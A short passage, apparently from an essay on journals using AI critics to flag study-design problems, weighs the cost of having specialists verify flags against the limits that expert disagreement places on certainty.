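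For a journal, this means having at least two specialists discuss an AI critic's objection to a study's design. If discussion increases the time needed for verification from 1 person-hour to 4, the 25% threshold rises to 50%, so fewer of these flags are worth examining.

Disagreement among experts also limits how certain anyone can be about a flag. If specialists agreed about disputed methods as often as they did on TASTE, a critic that perfectly reproduced one specialist's verdicts would match another's only 77% of the time, below the 85% accuracy needed for a public accusation. A journal could still publish the critic's objection as one side of a disagreement, alongside the authors' reply.
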